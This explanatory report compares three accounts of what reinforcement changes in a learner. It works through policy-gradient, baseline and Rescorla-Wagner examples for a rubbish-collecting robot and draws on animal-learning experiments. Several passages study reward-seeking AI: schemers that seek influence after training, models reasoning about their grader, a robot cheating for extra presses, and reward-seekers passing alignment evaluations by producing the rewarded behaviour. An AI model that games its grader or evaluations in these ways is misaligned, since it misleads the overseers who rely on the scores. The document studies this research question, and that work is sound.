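# When competing accounts of reinforcement predict the same experimental outcomes

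## Three accounts of what reinforcement does

Reinforcement is the change that a reward makes in an animal or a machine. Psychologists have studied it since the 1890s, mostly by feeding animals for doing something and watching whether they do it more. Computer scientists adopted the idea for reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores what an AI system does and adjusts the system after each score. Researchers agree that reward changes later behaviour, but they disagree about what it changes inside the learner. Experiments have had trouble settling this because the main accounts often predict the same behaviour.

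Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to put rubbish in a bin, in a room with blue walls. Each time a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, the trainer presses a button, which triggers an update to the neural network that runs the robot. After some weeks the robot is good at its job.

On the active-cognition account, each button press strengthened whatever was active in the network at that moment or just before it, including the rubbish detector, the routine that opens the gripper, and the part registering the blue wall behind the bin. On the reward-prediction account, the presses strengthened the parts that carried information about whether a press was coming. The sight of rubbish in the gripper above the bin carries such information. The blue wall doesn't, because it is there whether or not the trainer presses the button, so its detector stays unchanged. The desire account describes the robot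 after training. On this account, the robot represents the button press in some way and puts rubbish in the bin to get it. If it came to believe that the trainer also pressed the button for moving rubbish from one bin to another, it would start doing that.

The literature uses several of these terms loosely, so they are defined here. *Lecture 9* (Braun, 2020), a set of slides on theoretical neuroscience, uses "reinforcement" in a single sentence to mean both a kind of trial-and-error learning and the thing that the learner comes to expect. Below, *reward* is only the signal that a learning process uses to change future behaviour, such as a food pellet, a number or a button press. *Reinforcement* is the change itself. The robot's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each movement in each situation. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which earlier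 actions, cues or internal computations a reward changes, and by how much. *Contingency* is the degree to which reward is more likely after an action or cue than without it. It is high for dropping rubbish in the bin and zero for the wall. A *policy gradient* algorithm lets the system try actions and then raises the probability of each in proportion to how well it scored. *Prediction error* is the reward received minus the reward predicted, so a robot that fully expects the button press has an error of about zero when the press comes. In many models of learning, the change is driven by this error rather than by the reward itself.

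### Strengthening what was active

The active-cognition account goes back to the law of effect. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) said roughly that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat them next time. A cat that escapes from a box needn't understand why the door opened, or expect it to open again.

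Thorndike thought that a reward strengthens an act less when it comes later and when the animal is paying less attention to the act. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, and he expected a cat to learn the first fastest and almost certainly never learn the last. He also expected a cat that happens to push the button with its nose while mainly clawing at an opening to learn less about the button than a cat that was attending to its nose.

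The AI researcher Alex Turner applied Thorndike's idea to the computations inside the learner rather than to its responses. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses a rubbish-collecting robot much like the one above. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, so the button presses strengthen heuristics of the form "if the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, grab". Even if the robot later works out that the button causes its updates, Turner thinks it would not seize the button, because thoughts about getting the button pressed were not running when reward came and so were not strengthened.

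Turner answers two arguments that training should produce agents that pursue reward. The first is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. And if the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches some goal, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal. The second argument is that theorems guarantee convergence on the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that their conditions fail in practice, because a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. These answers seem to show only that neither selection nor the theorems settle what the trained agent wants.

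In November 2022, Turner edited the essay to withdraw the statement that reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever ran beforehand, because it is not true in general. He now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, he added a note restricting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Turner, the best-known recent advocate of the active-cognition account, has therefore given up its simplest version, though that version remains the easiest to test.

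Shard theory, a research programme on how a network's values depend on its history of rewards, gives a similar account with a more detailed mechanism. The overview *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue more or less by accident. The sugar activates inborn circuitry, which picks out recently active computations and gives them "more staying power". The overview suggests that the circuitry might do this by taking everything that ran in the last thirty seconds and subtracting what was running just before. Random twitches are strengthened somewhat too, but they are as likely to come before a bad outcome the next time, so the strengthening doesn't build up.

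That rule subtracts the blue wall because the robot had it in view before the half-minute began. Shard theory then predicts, as the reward-prediction account does, that the wall detector gains nothing. "Active" can mean running at the time, newly running, or (as with Thorndike's cat) prominent in what the learner is doing. An experimenter who wants to refute the active-cognition account has to say which meaning the experiment tests.

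### Strengthening what predicts reward

Thorndike tried to refute the rival view that learners find out which events go together and use that knowledge when choosing, without reward stamping anything in. Estes (1967), in *Reinforcement in Human Learning*, called the dispute a question of information versus effect and reported ten years of experiments on it.

In one experiment, students learned lists of twelve pairs, each a double letter with a double digit. One group of 24 saw the right answer straight after each attempt. Another 24 alternated between seeing the pairs on one pass through the list and answering without feedback on the next, so a correct answer generally went unconfirmed for more than a minute. Both groups saw the pairs equally often. If immediate confirmation strengthens the answer that came before it, the group with immediate feedback should have learned faster. It was slightly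 slower, taking 8.96 trials to reach a perfect pass against the other group's 7.71, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

In a later experiment, forty students saw pairs of cards with nonsense syllables on them. They had to pick the more valuable card and guess its exact value, and they earned points only if both were right. For certain cards, each with two possible values, the experimenter always displayed the value that the student had not guessed, so students could learn what these cards were worth but never earned points from them. Estes then put the cards into new pairs to see which ones the students preferred. Students chose cards worth 3 or 4 points in 73 per cent of pairings when the cards had never earned them points, and chose matching cards that had earned them points about half the time in 74 per cent. Among cards worth 1 or 2 points the gap was wider, 17 per cent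 against 25, and Estes thought it was probably real. He concluded that rewards guide choice once the learner knows about them, but granted that he had not ruled out a strengthening effect.

A defender of Thorndike can reasonably reply that the student who picked a card that never paid still saw a number above zero, and so knew the card was right. That knowledge may have been satisfying enough. The subjects were also adults who had been told to learn, so their situation was very different from that of a cat in a box.

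Estes's theory was a precursor of the reward-prediction account. He held that stimulus, response and outcome become associated simply by occurring together, whatever the outcome is worth. His theory did not explain why a learner would ignore a cue that adds no new information. That explanation came from work on Pavlovian conditioning, where a signal such as a light comes before food. Leon Kamin showed in the 1960s that if a light already predicts the food and the experimenter then adds a tone, the animal may learn little or nothing about the tone, an effect called *blocking*. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a model in which learning depends on prediction error. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, described the animal as comparing what it expected with what happened and correcting its knowledge by some fraction of the difference.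 When the light already leads the animal to expect the food, little error remains to produce learning about the tone.

The Rescorla-Wagner model spread well beyond animal learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes its use in social psychology, human categorization and other fields. The model also changed how psychologists describe conditioning. Rescorla's *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988) describes the animal as learning relations among events so as to represent its environment, and rejects mere pairing as an inadequate description of this learning. But Rescorla also called the 1972 model "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". For instance, it implies that the associative strengths of two cues presented together with food must change by the same amount, and his later experiments found conditions in which this may be false. The evidence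 for the model comes from experiments with lights and tones outside the animal, so applying the same rule to computations inside an AI system's network requires an extra assumption.

### Producing an agent that wants reward

The desire account grew out of the work of psychologists who thought the law of effect left out what the animal knows and wants. Edward Tolman argued from the 1930s on that a rat in a maze learns the layout and what it will find there, and draws on that knowledge when it is hungry. In 1972, Robert Bolles proposed that animals acquire expectancies (food follows this signal, food follows this act) instead of the strengthened responses Thorndike had proposed. In the same decade, Dalbir Bindra suggested that a cue for food takes on some of the food's power to attract.

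In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) traces this line to his own theory of incentive salience and distinguishes two things that people usually call wanting. Cognitive wanting relies on memory and on expectations about which act brings which outcome. Incentive salience, which he writes as "wanting" in quotation marks, is the pull of a cue on an animal that meets it in the right bodily state, and it depends on dopamine systems.

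One experiment shows that incentive salience can move an animal without a belief that the outcome is worth having. Rats learned that a lever appearing through the wall meant a mouthful of water three times saltier than the ocean, and they shrank from the lever. Drugs then put the rats into a state of sodium depletion that they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt in that state. They had never been rewarded for approaching the lever, and they had no experience from which to conclude that the salt would now taste good. Of Berridge's two kinds of wanting, cognitive wanting is the one that matches the desire account.

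AI researchers have independently adopted similar language. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use "X-seeker" for a pattern of computation that favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. A reward-seeker is an X-seeker whose X is reward. They list it alongside other motivations that could do equally well in training, including schemers, which seek influence after training to serve some further goal, and patchworks of narrower drives. They note that calling a system a reward-seeker helps predict its outputs but doesn't imply that any part of the network is structured like a motive.

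### A process and its product

The active-cognition and reward-prediction accounts describe how reward changes a learner, while the desire account describes what the learner is like afterwards. Either process could produce a robot that wants button presses or one that merely tidies up. So the desire account can be true together with one of the others, and a finding about credit assignment is not enough to determine what the robot wants.

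Turner's essay illustrates this with an example, although its main argument is against reward-seeking. You go out for pizza with friends, take a bite, and the taste triggers reward. Beforehand you were thinking that it would be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop was nearby. Credit assignment treats those thoughts as partly responsible for the reward and makes them more likely to recur in similar situations, so you become someone who goes out for pizza with friends. If you had also been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" on the way there, the same process would strengthen that thought too, and you would become a little more the kind of person who does things because they will be rewarding. Turner adds that you would still have been thinking about the shop and the slice in this second case, so reward wouldn't strengthen the reward-focused thoughts alone.

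The active-cognition account therefore can't rule out desire, which on this account depends on what the learner was thinking. If the reward-prediction account's rule also applies to thoughts, a thought about reward would gain strength only if it also provided information about the coming reward that the learner's other thoughts had not already provided.

Turner could plausibly assume that the robot had no thoughts about the button at the start. That assumption is much less plausible for a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and tests before it receives its first reward, and Turner says that he had not tried to analyse that case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined snapshots of an OpenAI model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On tasks designed to reveal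 reward-seeking, 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from two of the snapshots contained written reasoning about the *grader*, the automatic process that scores outputs. This reasoning resembles the second diner's thoughts. Reward could have strengthened it, but its presence doesn't show that reward did so.

Whether an agent desires reward needs a separate test. From here on, this report tests whether the agent's choices follow its beliefs about what brings reward. The experimenter changes the belief, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the choice changes. For the robot, that means convincing it that the trainer now rewards moving rubbish between bins, then watching what it does before it can learn from any new press. Højmark and colleagues run an equivalent test on language models. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences,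 then measure how far the copies' behaviour diverges.

A robot can pass this test whether it wants presses for their own sake or only because they keep it from being switched off. It can also pass to a greater or lesser degree, and may pass on one kind of task but not another. The test also differs from Turner's standard. His "reward optimizer" reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, and it may do so without representing reward at all. A robot might shuffle rubbish between bins when it believes that this earns presses, yet choose a clean room over a press when it can't have both. That robot passes the belief test but isn't a reward optimizer. This would not surprise Turner, who expected trained agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary matter.

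## Turning each account into a prediction

The belief test could falsify the desire account, but the other two accounts have no such test yet. The claim that "reward strengthens what was active" will fit almost any result until somebody specifies how much each thing should change and in which direction.

One small example is enough for all three accounts. The robot picks up a piece of rubbish and thinks about the button press with probability p = 0.1, and about the rubbish otherwise. It then drops the rubbish in the bin or on the floor, and the trainer presses the button only if the rubbish goes in the bin. A thought can therefore affect reward only by changing which action follows. The robot samples its thought at random, much as a language model samples the words of its written reasoning.

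The most literal model of the active-cognition account adds a fixed amount to the strength of whichever thought came before a press. Suppose both thoughts lead to the bin 60 per cent of the time. In an average episode, the reward-thought gains 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 units, and the rubbish-thought gains 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the reward-thought led to the bin 90 per cent of the time, it would still gain only 0.09. The model therefore predicts that the more common thought will gain more strength even when the rarer one works better, but policy gradient algorithms don't behave that way.

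### The policy-gradient update

REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient algorithm. After each episode it changes every adjustable number in the network by

η × (R − b) × slope

Here η is the learning rate, R is the reward and b is a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected reward. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. The slope is how fast the log-probability of the action the robot just took changes as that number increases.

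In a choice between two options, a single number, the *logit*, can set the probability p of choosing the first. The logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −2.2 when p is 0.1. The log-probability of the option chosen, plotted against the logit, has slope 1 − p if that option was the first and −p if it was the second. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two slopes to analyse language models trained with unreliable graders.

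With η = 1 and no baseline, the reward-thought's logit rises by 0.9 if the robot has that thought and then earns a press, and falls by 0.1 if it has the rubbish-thought and then earns a press. Without a press, nothing changes. Anyone who looked only at single episodes would think the active-cognition account was right, since each press raises the logit of the thought that came before it and lowers the logit of the absent one.

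The average is different. Write s₁ for the chance of a press after the reward-thought and s₀ for the chance after the rubbish-thought. The expected change in the reward-thought's logit is

p × s₁ × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × s₀ × p = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

If the chance of reward is 0.6 with or without the reward-thought, the thought gains an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054 per episode and loses 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054. The expected change is zero because its rare, large gains offset its frequent, small losses. If the chance is 0.9 with the thought and 0.6 without it, the average gain rises to 0.081 and the expected change is 0.027. The difference between the two chances, s₁ − s₀, is the contingency between the thought and the reward. After a single rewarded episode, policy gradient strengthens whichever thought was active, but on average it strengthens the thought that predicts success.

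Rad and colleagues tested the same formula on answers rather than thoughts. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python programming problems and corrupted the grader by varying amounts. Here the contingency is the rate at which the grader passes correct programs minus the rate at which it passes incorrect ones. As the formula predicts, accuracy on held-out problems improved when the contingency was positive and got worse when it was negative.

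### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a baseline does not alter the expected change. The average slope is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0, so any constant multiplied by the slope also averages to zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the condition that the baseline must not depend on the action taken. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a set of proofs for learners, covers a related case. The basic policy gradient credits each action with the reward of the whole episode, but the contribution from reward received before the action also averages to zero.

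But single episodes look very different with a baseline. In the case with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the average reward is 0.63, a natural baseline.

| Episode | How often | Change in reward-thought's logit, no baseline | Same, baseline 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-thought, press | 9% | +0.9 | +0.333 |
| Reward-thought, no press | 1% | 0 | −0.567 |
| Rubbish-thought, press | 54% | −0.1 | −0.037 |
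| Rubbish-thought, no press | 36% | 0 | +0.063 |
| Average | | +0.027 | +0.027 |

In the fourth kind of episode, the reward-thought gains strength even though it was absent and no reward came, because the rubbish-thought was followed by less reward than expected. The literal active-cognition rule cannot produce this. The baseline also makes the average change easier to detect, because it reduces the standard deviation of the change from about 0.28 to 0.12 per episode. With the thought's probability held at 0.1, an experimenter would need roughly 425 episodes to put the average two standard errors above zero without the baseline, and roughly 80 with it.

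The baseline for a thought has to be estimated from what came before the thought, and it is easy to get this wrong. Suppose a second network estimates the expected reward after reading the robot's thought, and learns to predict 0.9 after one thought and 0.6 after the other. If the experimenter uses those estimates as the baseline for the thought itself, the expected advantage is zero in both cases, so on average training doesn't reinforce either thought, however useful it is.

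Many language-model developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt in the group succeeds, every advantage is zero and none of the thoughts in those attempts is reinforced. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) works through groups of three where the reward goes to whichever of two answers most attempts gave. Under plain REINFORCE, the unanimous groups produce all of the average movement because the two-to-one groups cancel out. With the group average as a baseline, the two-to-one groups produce all of it instead. A researcher who inspected only unanimous groups would therefore see strong reinforcement under plain REINFORCE and none with the baseline, though both push the average in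 the same direction.

A badly chosen baseline can also bring back something close to the literal rule. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied agents choosing among a few actions with fixed rewards. When the baseline is very low, nearly every action's reward exceeds it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which they call committal behaviour. In one test, the better of two actions gave a reward of 1, the worse gave 0, and the baseline was −1. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 per cent settled on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. In a test with three actions, a high and a low baseline gave equally noisy updates, but runs got stuck on an inferior action only with the low one.

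Those agents used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove a better result for the plain version. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the natural variant. Using the average reward as the baseline makes updates less aggressive, rather than less noisy, and this keeps the probability of the best action from falling to zero.

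The baseline may also change during training. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives an example with two completions, "wedding", which has a reward of 1, and "party", which has a reward of 0.5. The baseline starts at zero and then equals the last reward received. The first "wedding" is above the baseline, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The baseline is now 1, so a "party" falls below it, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 0.82 and lowers the baseline to 0.5. The next "wedding" is above the baseline again, and its probability reaches 0.88. This can continue indefinitely, because each "party" lowers the baseline below the reward for "wedding".

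### Random drift in short runs

A single run can show a change even when the expected change is zero. Suppose both thoughts lead to the bin 60 per cent of the time and there is no baseline. In 54 per cent of ten-episode runs, the robot never has a reward-thought that ends in a press, so that thought's logit can only fall or stay the same. In the other runs, it jumps at least once. Depending on luck, someone who ran the experiment once could report that reward weakens thoughts about reward or that it strongly reinforces them.

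Longer runs help less than one might hope, because even after a hundred episodes the noise can be about as large as a real effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logit then has a standard deviation of about 0.23, enough to move the thought's probability from 10 per cent to about 8 or 12 without any contingency. A real difference in success of 0.9 against 0.6 would on average raise it to about 13 per cent. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help separate the effect from the noise, since it shrinks both by the same factor, but more episodes, a baseline and many independent runs do.

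Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that the drift doesn't cancel out with further training. In their model of GRPO, two equally correct ways of solving a problem keep their relative probabilities on average, but nothing pulls these probabilities back once sampling noise has moved them. The policy drifts until it settles on one solution or a small set of them. So an experimenter who found that a trained robot had only reward-thoughts could not infer from this alone that those thoughts had ever worked better.

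Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, go further and argue that the more probable of two equally correct answers also gains on average. In their simulation, GRPO concentrated on whichever correct answer was most likely at the start, and when all the correct answers started equally likely, it collapsed onto an arbitrary one. The disagreement seems to come from how the two papers model an update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model the probabilities as changing continuously, so equally good answers grow by the same proportion. Lochab and colleagues update the logits in steps, which gives the likelier answer more of the gain as long as some attempts fail.

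Giving the robot a third thought, a daydream that always ends with rubbish on the floor, reproduces the effect. Suppose the reward-thought, the rubbish-thought and the daydream have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, each with its own logit, and the first two lead to the bin 80 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.56. The expected change in each logit is the thought's probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and 0.56, which gives +0.024, +0.144 and −0.168. With small steps, the reward-thought becomes slightly *less* probable, although it succeeds more often than average, because the rubbish-thought gains slightly more probability than the daydream loses. The formula p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀) is exact for a choice between two thoughts but can mislead when there are more, so anyone designing a test should calculate the prediction for the options the agent really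 has.

If reward is random, contingency is zero and plain REINFORCE should produce only drift, but the algorithms in common use may not behave this way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting results from language models trained on random rewards. One group reported striking gains for Qwen-Math models on a set of maths problems. It attributed them to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a probability, which can favour answers that were already likely. Another group found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss, and attributed the earlier result to details of the algorithm and evaluation. Until that dispute is settled, it would be wise to train some copies on random reward and measure the effect on the thought rather than assume it is zero.

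### Which weights a reward changes

The thoughts discussed so far are ones the robot samples. Turner withdrew a claim about antecedent computations from *Reward is not the optimization target*. That claim was about computations inside the network, most of which are not sampled but run every time the same input arrives. His note doesn't explain what is wrong with the claim, but a network with two hidden units is enough to show it.

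Let one unit respond to rubbish and the other to the blue wall, and suppose both are in view. Each unit multiplies its input by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this a ReLU unit. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products to get the logit for choosing the bin. The robot chooses the bin and earns a press, with no baseline. Two rules then give the update:

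- An outgoing weight changes by η × (1 − p) × the unit's output.
- An incoming weight changes by η × (1 − p) × the outgoing weight × the input, provided the unit is on.

In these rules, p is the probability of choosing the bin. Both inputs and both incoming weights start at 1. The rubbish unit has an outgoing weight of +1 and the wall unit has one of −1, so the wall pushes the robot away from the bin. The logit is zero and p is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the press raises both of the rubbish unit's weights by 0.05, as we would expect from the active-cognition account. But it also moves the wall unit's outgoing weight from −1 to −0.95 and its incoming weight from 1 to 0.95. These changes reduce the wall unit's activity and its influence on the choice, even though it was as active as the rubbish unit before the reward. Policy gradient thus weakens an active computation that made the rewarded action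 less likely.

If the wall unit's outgoing weight starts at zero, the unit is active but has no effect on the choice. The update leaves its incoming weight unchanged but raises its outgoing weight by about 0.027, so the wall now influences the robot. It would be odd to describe this as reinforcing an existing computation, since the link from wall to bin is new. Turner's essay already described reward as creating new lines of cognition, which fits poorly with the claim he later dropped.

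In the final case, the wall unit's incoming weight is −1. The unit's output is zero, so its outgoing weight gets no update. Because it is a ReLU unit, a slight change to its incoming weight leaves the output at zero, so that weight has a slope of zero and gets no update either. This part of the original claim holds up best: if a unit for thoughts about the button never fires while the robot works, presses don't change it directly. But the unit may fire on some other input, and in a deeper network the update also changes earlier layers, which can switch on a unit that used to be silent.

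The reward-prediction account held for sampled thoughts after averaging over episodes, but it fails here even with averaging. The expected change in the wall unit's outgoing weight is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between bin and floor. This is positive as long as the bin earns more reward, even though the wall is always present and doesn't indicate which action will be rewarded. The wall's influence can be removed only if the robot encounters the wall in situations where choosing the bin isn't rewarded. Policy gradient thus credits the things the agent samples according to whether reward depends on them, but it can also credit things that accompany those samples and have no effect on reward. An experiment on written reasoning and one on hidden activations could therefore get opposite results from the same algorithm.

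Turner still defends a weaker idea in a footnote. He says that "reward reinforces existing thoughts" is really a claim about how updates depend on the network's existing weights, and he expects the network to learn more easily when it can build on concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. That seems plausible, but it predicts which generalizations will be easy to learn, not that everything active at the time of a reward will be strengthened.

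### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The Rescorla-Wagner rule applies to predictions rather than to choices. Each cue has a strength V, the amount of reward it leads the learner to expect. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α reflects how noticeable the cue is, β is the learning rate for the reward, and λ is the level of prediction the outcome supports, which is 1 for a press and 0 for no press. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so λ − ΣV is the prediction error.

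For the robot, the room is a cue that is always present, and the reward-thought is a second cue present in one episode out of ten. We set αβ to 0.1 for both. If the first episode contains the reward-thought and a press, the prediction error is 1, and both cues gain 0.1. At this stage, the rule gives a thought that played no part in causing the press the same credit as the active-cognition account would.

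The difference appears once the room alone predicts the usual success rate of 0.6. A press after the reward-thought now adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the thought's strength, and a failure subtracts 0.06. If the thought also leads to success 60 per cent of the time, these changes cancel on average, and any strength the thought gained earlier fades. If it leads to success 90 per cent of the time, it gains an average of 0.03 per appearance at first and levels off at 0.3, which is the contingency. Subtracting what is already predicted also produces blocking.

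In the two-thought example, Rescorla-Wagner and REINFORCE predict that a sampled thought gains under the same conditions, but they predict different limits to the gain. The Rescorla-Wagner strength stops at 0.3, while REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of the better thought toward 1 for as long as the robot sometimes has the other one. Because V is a prediction and not a tendency to think something, testing the reward-prediction account on thoughts requires an added assumption about how a higher V makes a thought more frequent. If the account's prediction fails, that assumption may be what is wrong.

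### An agent that acts on its beliefs

The desire account needs the simplest model of the three. The agent has beliefs about how likely each action is to earn reward, and it picks the action with the highest value. If it believes that the bin earns a press with probability 0.9 and the floor with probability 0.1, it uses the bin. If someone tells it that the trainer has swapped the rule, and it believes this, it drops the next piece on the floor without needing an update to its weights.

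By contrast, a robot with a fixed habit of using the bin for 99 pieces in every 100 needs 100 episodes on average to drop one piece on the floor and find that this is now rewarded. The desire account is the easiest of the three to test because the gap between switching at once and waiting for new rewards is much larger than the gap between the two learning rules.

A robot may ignore the message because it didn't believe it, so the experimenter has to check the belief separately. A robot that switches at once may well have been trained with REINFORCE. If messages about which actions are rewarded were accurate during training, the algorithm can produce a network that uses them, and training across many tasks with different rewards may favour such a network. An immediate switch therefore rules out a fixed habit but not policy-gradient training. The belief model also doesn't predict that the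 reward-thought will become more common, since an agent can act on a belief without stating it in its reasoning.

| Model | Process | Resulting policy | Response to new information about what earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal active-cognition rule | Each reward adds a fixed amount to whatever was present | Common thoughts and actions become more common, even when rarer ones work better | No change until new rewards arrive |
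| REINFORCE | Each episode moves the weights by advantage times slope; in a two-way choice, the average change follows contingency | Favours choices that earn more, with random drift between equals; may or may not represent reward | A fixed habit waits for new rewards; a network that learned to use such messages can switch at once |
| Rescorla-Wagner | Prediction error changes every cue present; idle cues gain early and then lose it | A set of predictions, which needs a further rule to produce actions | Predictions change only through further trials |
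| Belief-based agent | Leaves open how the agent came to want reward | Picks the action it believes is most likely to earn reward | Switches at once if it believes the information |

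## Designs in which all three accounts predict the same behaviour

A belief-based agent and a fixed habit respond differently when the trainer changes what earns a press. Many experimenters never make that change and simply reward a behaviour, measure how much of it they get, and interpret the measurement as support for the account they started with. The table lists six results of this kind for the rubbish-collecting robot. In the last row, cheating means taking rubbish out of the bin and dropping it back in to earn a second press.

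| Result | Active-cognition account | Reward-prediction account | Desire account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot improves during training | Each press strengthens the binning routine | The routine predicts presses, so it gains strength | The robot learns what earns presses |
| Trained robots outscore untrained ones | Their routine has had more presses | Training has found the best predictors | They know better how to get presses |
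| The robot prefers the bin that earns more | A larger reward strengthens more | That bin predicts more reward | The robot wants more reward |
| Binning declines when presses stop | Unrewarded attempts build up inhibition | The predicted press fails to come, so the prediction falls | The robot concludes that binning no longer pays |
| Relearning is quick | The old routine survived under the inhibition | The old prediction survived, at least in part | One press shows that binning pays again |
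| The robot cheats when cheating pays | It was cheating when presses came | Cheating predicts presses | Cheating gets presses |

### Learning curves and final scores

Researchers have looked at the shape of learning curves for evidence of how animals learn. If reward gradually strengthens a habit, improvement should be slow, whereas an animal that works out what earns reward should improve suddenly. *Slow or sudden* traces this idea to early studies of discrimination learning, in which researchers argued over whether animals learned by trial and error or tested hypotheses. Later researchers mostly averaged the curves of many animals, which hides sudden learning. If ten robots each jump from 10 to 90 per cent correct, one robot per session, their average rises by a steady 8 percentage points a session. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's early warning that an infinite variety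 of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

Individual learning curves are ambiguous too. Suppose REINFORCE trains one robot with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline. The robot always earns a press for using the bin and never for using the floor. If it starts out using the bin 1 per cent of the time, it needs about 1,000 episodes to reach 10 per cent, because it rarely tries the bin and so rarely earns a press. It then needs about 270 more to reach 90 per cent. The robot needs no beliefs about presses to produce this curve, even though it looks like a long period of ignorance followed by an insight.

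Extensive practice doesn't show whether a rat is pressing a lever out of habit or for the food either. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed a lever for food pellets whenever a tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed only because they valued the pellet. In a different procedure, where rats can press throughout a long session, about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the rat still wants the food. Because the two kinds of pressing can look the same during training, Bouton's group told them apart by making the pellets unappealing.

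The same problem affects tests of AI systems. Højmark and colleagues note that a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model that pursues what its developers intend. This also applies to alignment evaluations, because a reward-seeker that recognizes which behaviour the evaluation rewards will produce it.

### Choosing the larger reward

A preference for the larger reward fits every account, but a more exact pattern of choices can narrow the possibilities slightly. Fruit flies and many other animals divide their choices among options roughly in proportion to the reward each has yielded, which psychologists call operant matching. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* describes a proof by Loewenstein and Seung that matching follows from any rule that changes connections according to the covariance between reward and neural activity. Covariance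 is the average product of two quantities after subtracting the mean from at least one of them.

The literal active-cognition rule subtracts nothing, so exact matching would count against it. But a learner can subtract either the average reward or the average activity and get the same covariance, so matching doesn't show that the animal compares each reward with what it expected. Matching also doesn't rule out an animal that wants reward and knows where to find it, because such an animal would also divide its visits if an option became more likely to give a reward the longer it was neglected.

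### When reward stops

In psychology, *extinction* is the decline of a behaviour after reward stops. Suppose 100 trained robots always use the bin, and the trainer then stops pressing the button. At least three processes could produce exactly the same decline.

The first is inhibition. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction* presents a model in which reward increases the drive towards a response, the absence of reward increases a separate inhibition, and the response with the strongest net drive wins. The active-cognition account needs some addition like this, because its literal rule only adds strength. REINFORCE without a baseline has the same gap, because zero reward means zero update, so the robot would go on using the bin indefinitely. If the drive stays at 1 and each unrewarded attempt moves the inhibition a tenth of the remaining way towards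 1, the net drive is 0.9 after one attempt, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three.

Unlearning gives the same numbers. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with αβ = 0.1, the prediction falls by 10% each time an expected press does not occur, from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81.

A change of belief can produce the same results. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes extinction as learning that the response no longer leads to reward. A robot that wants presses might continue at full rate until it learns this, then quit at once. If a tenth of the remaining robots quit after each attempt, 90 of the 100 are still using the bin after one attempt and 81 after two. After ten attempts, all three processes leave binning at 35 per cent of its original level, if the robots' binning rate is proportional to net drive or prediction in the first two cases. Individual records would reveal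 robots that quit abruptly, but would not identify a change of belief in robots whose confidence in the trainer faded gradually.

An animal's behaviour after extinction can rule out one version of unlearning. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) explain in *The computational nature of memory modification* that the Rescorla-Wagner model implies extinction erases the original association, which researchers widely accept is wrong. An extinguished response can return after a delay, after the animal encounters the original outcome again, or when the animal goes back to where it first learned. Gershman and colleagues keep the model's error-correcting update but let the animal infer which hidden cause is producing its experiences. When the outcome stops coming, the animal may infer a new cause and learn about that one, leaving the old association largely intact.

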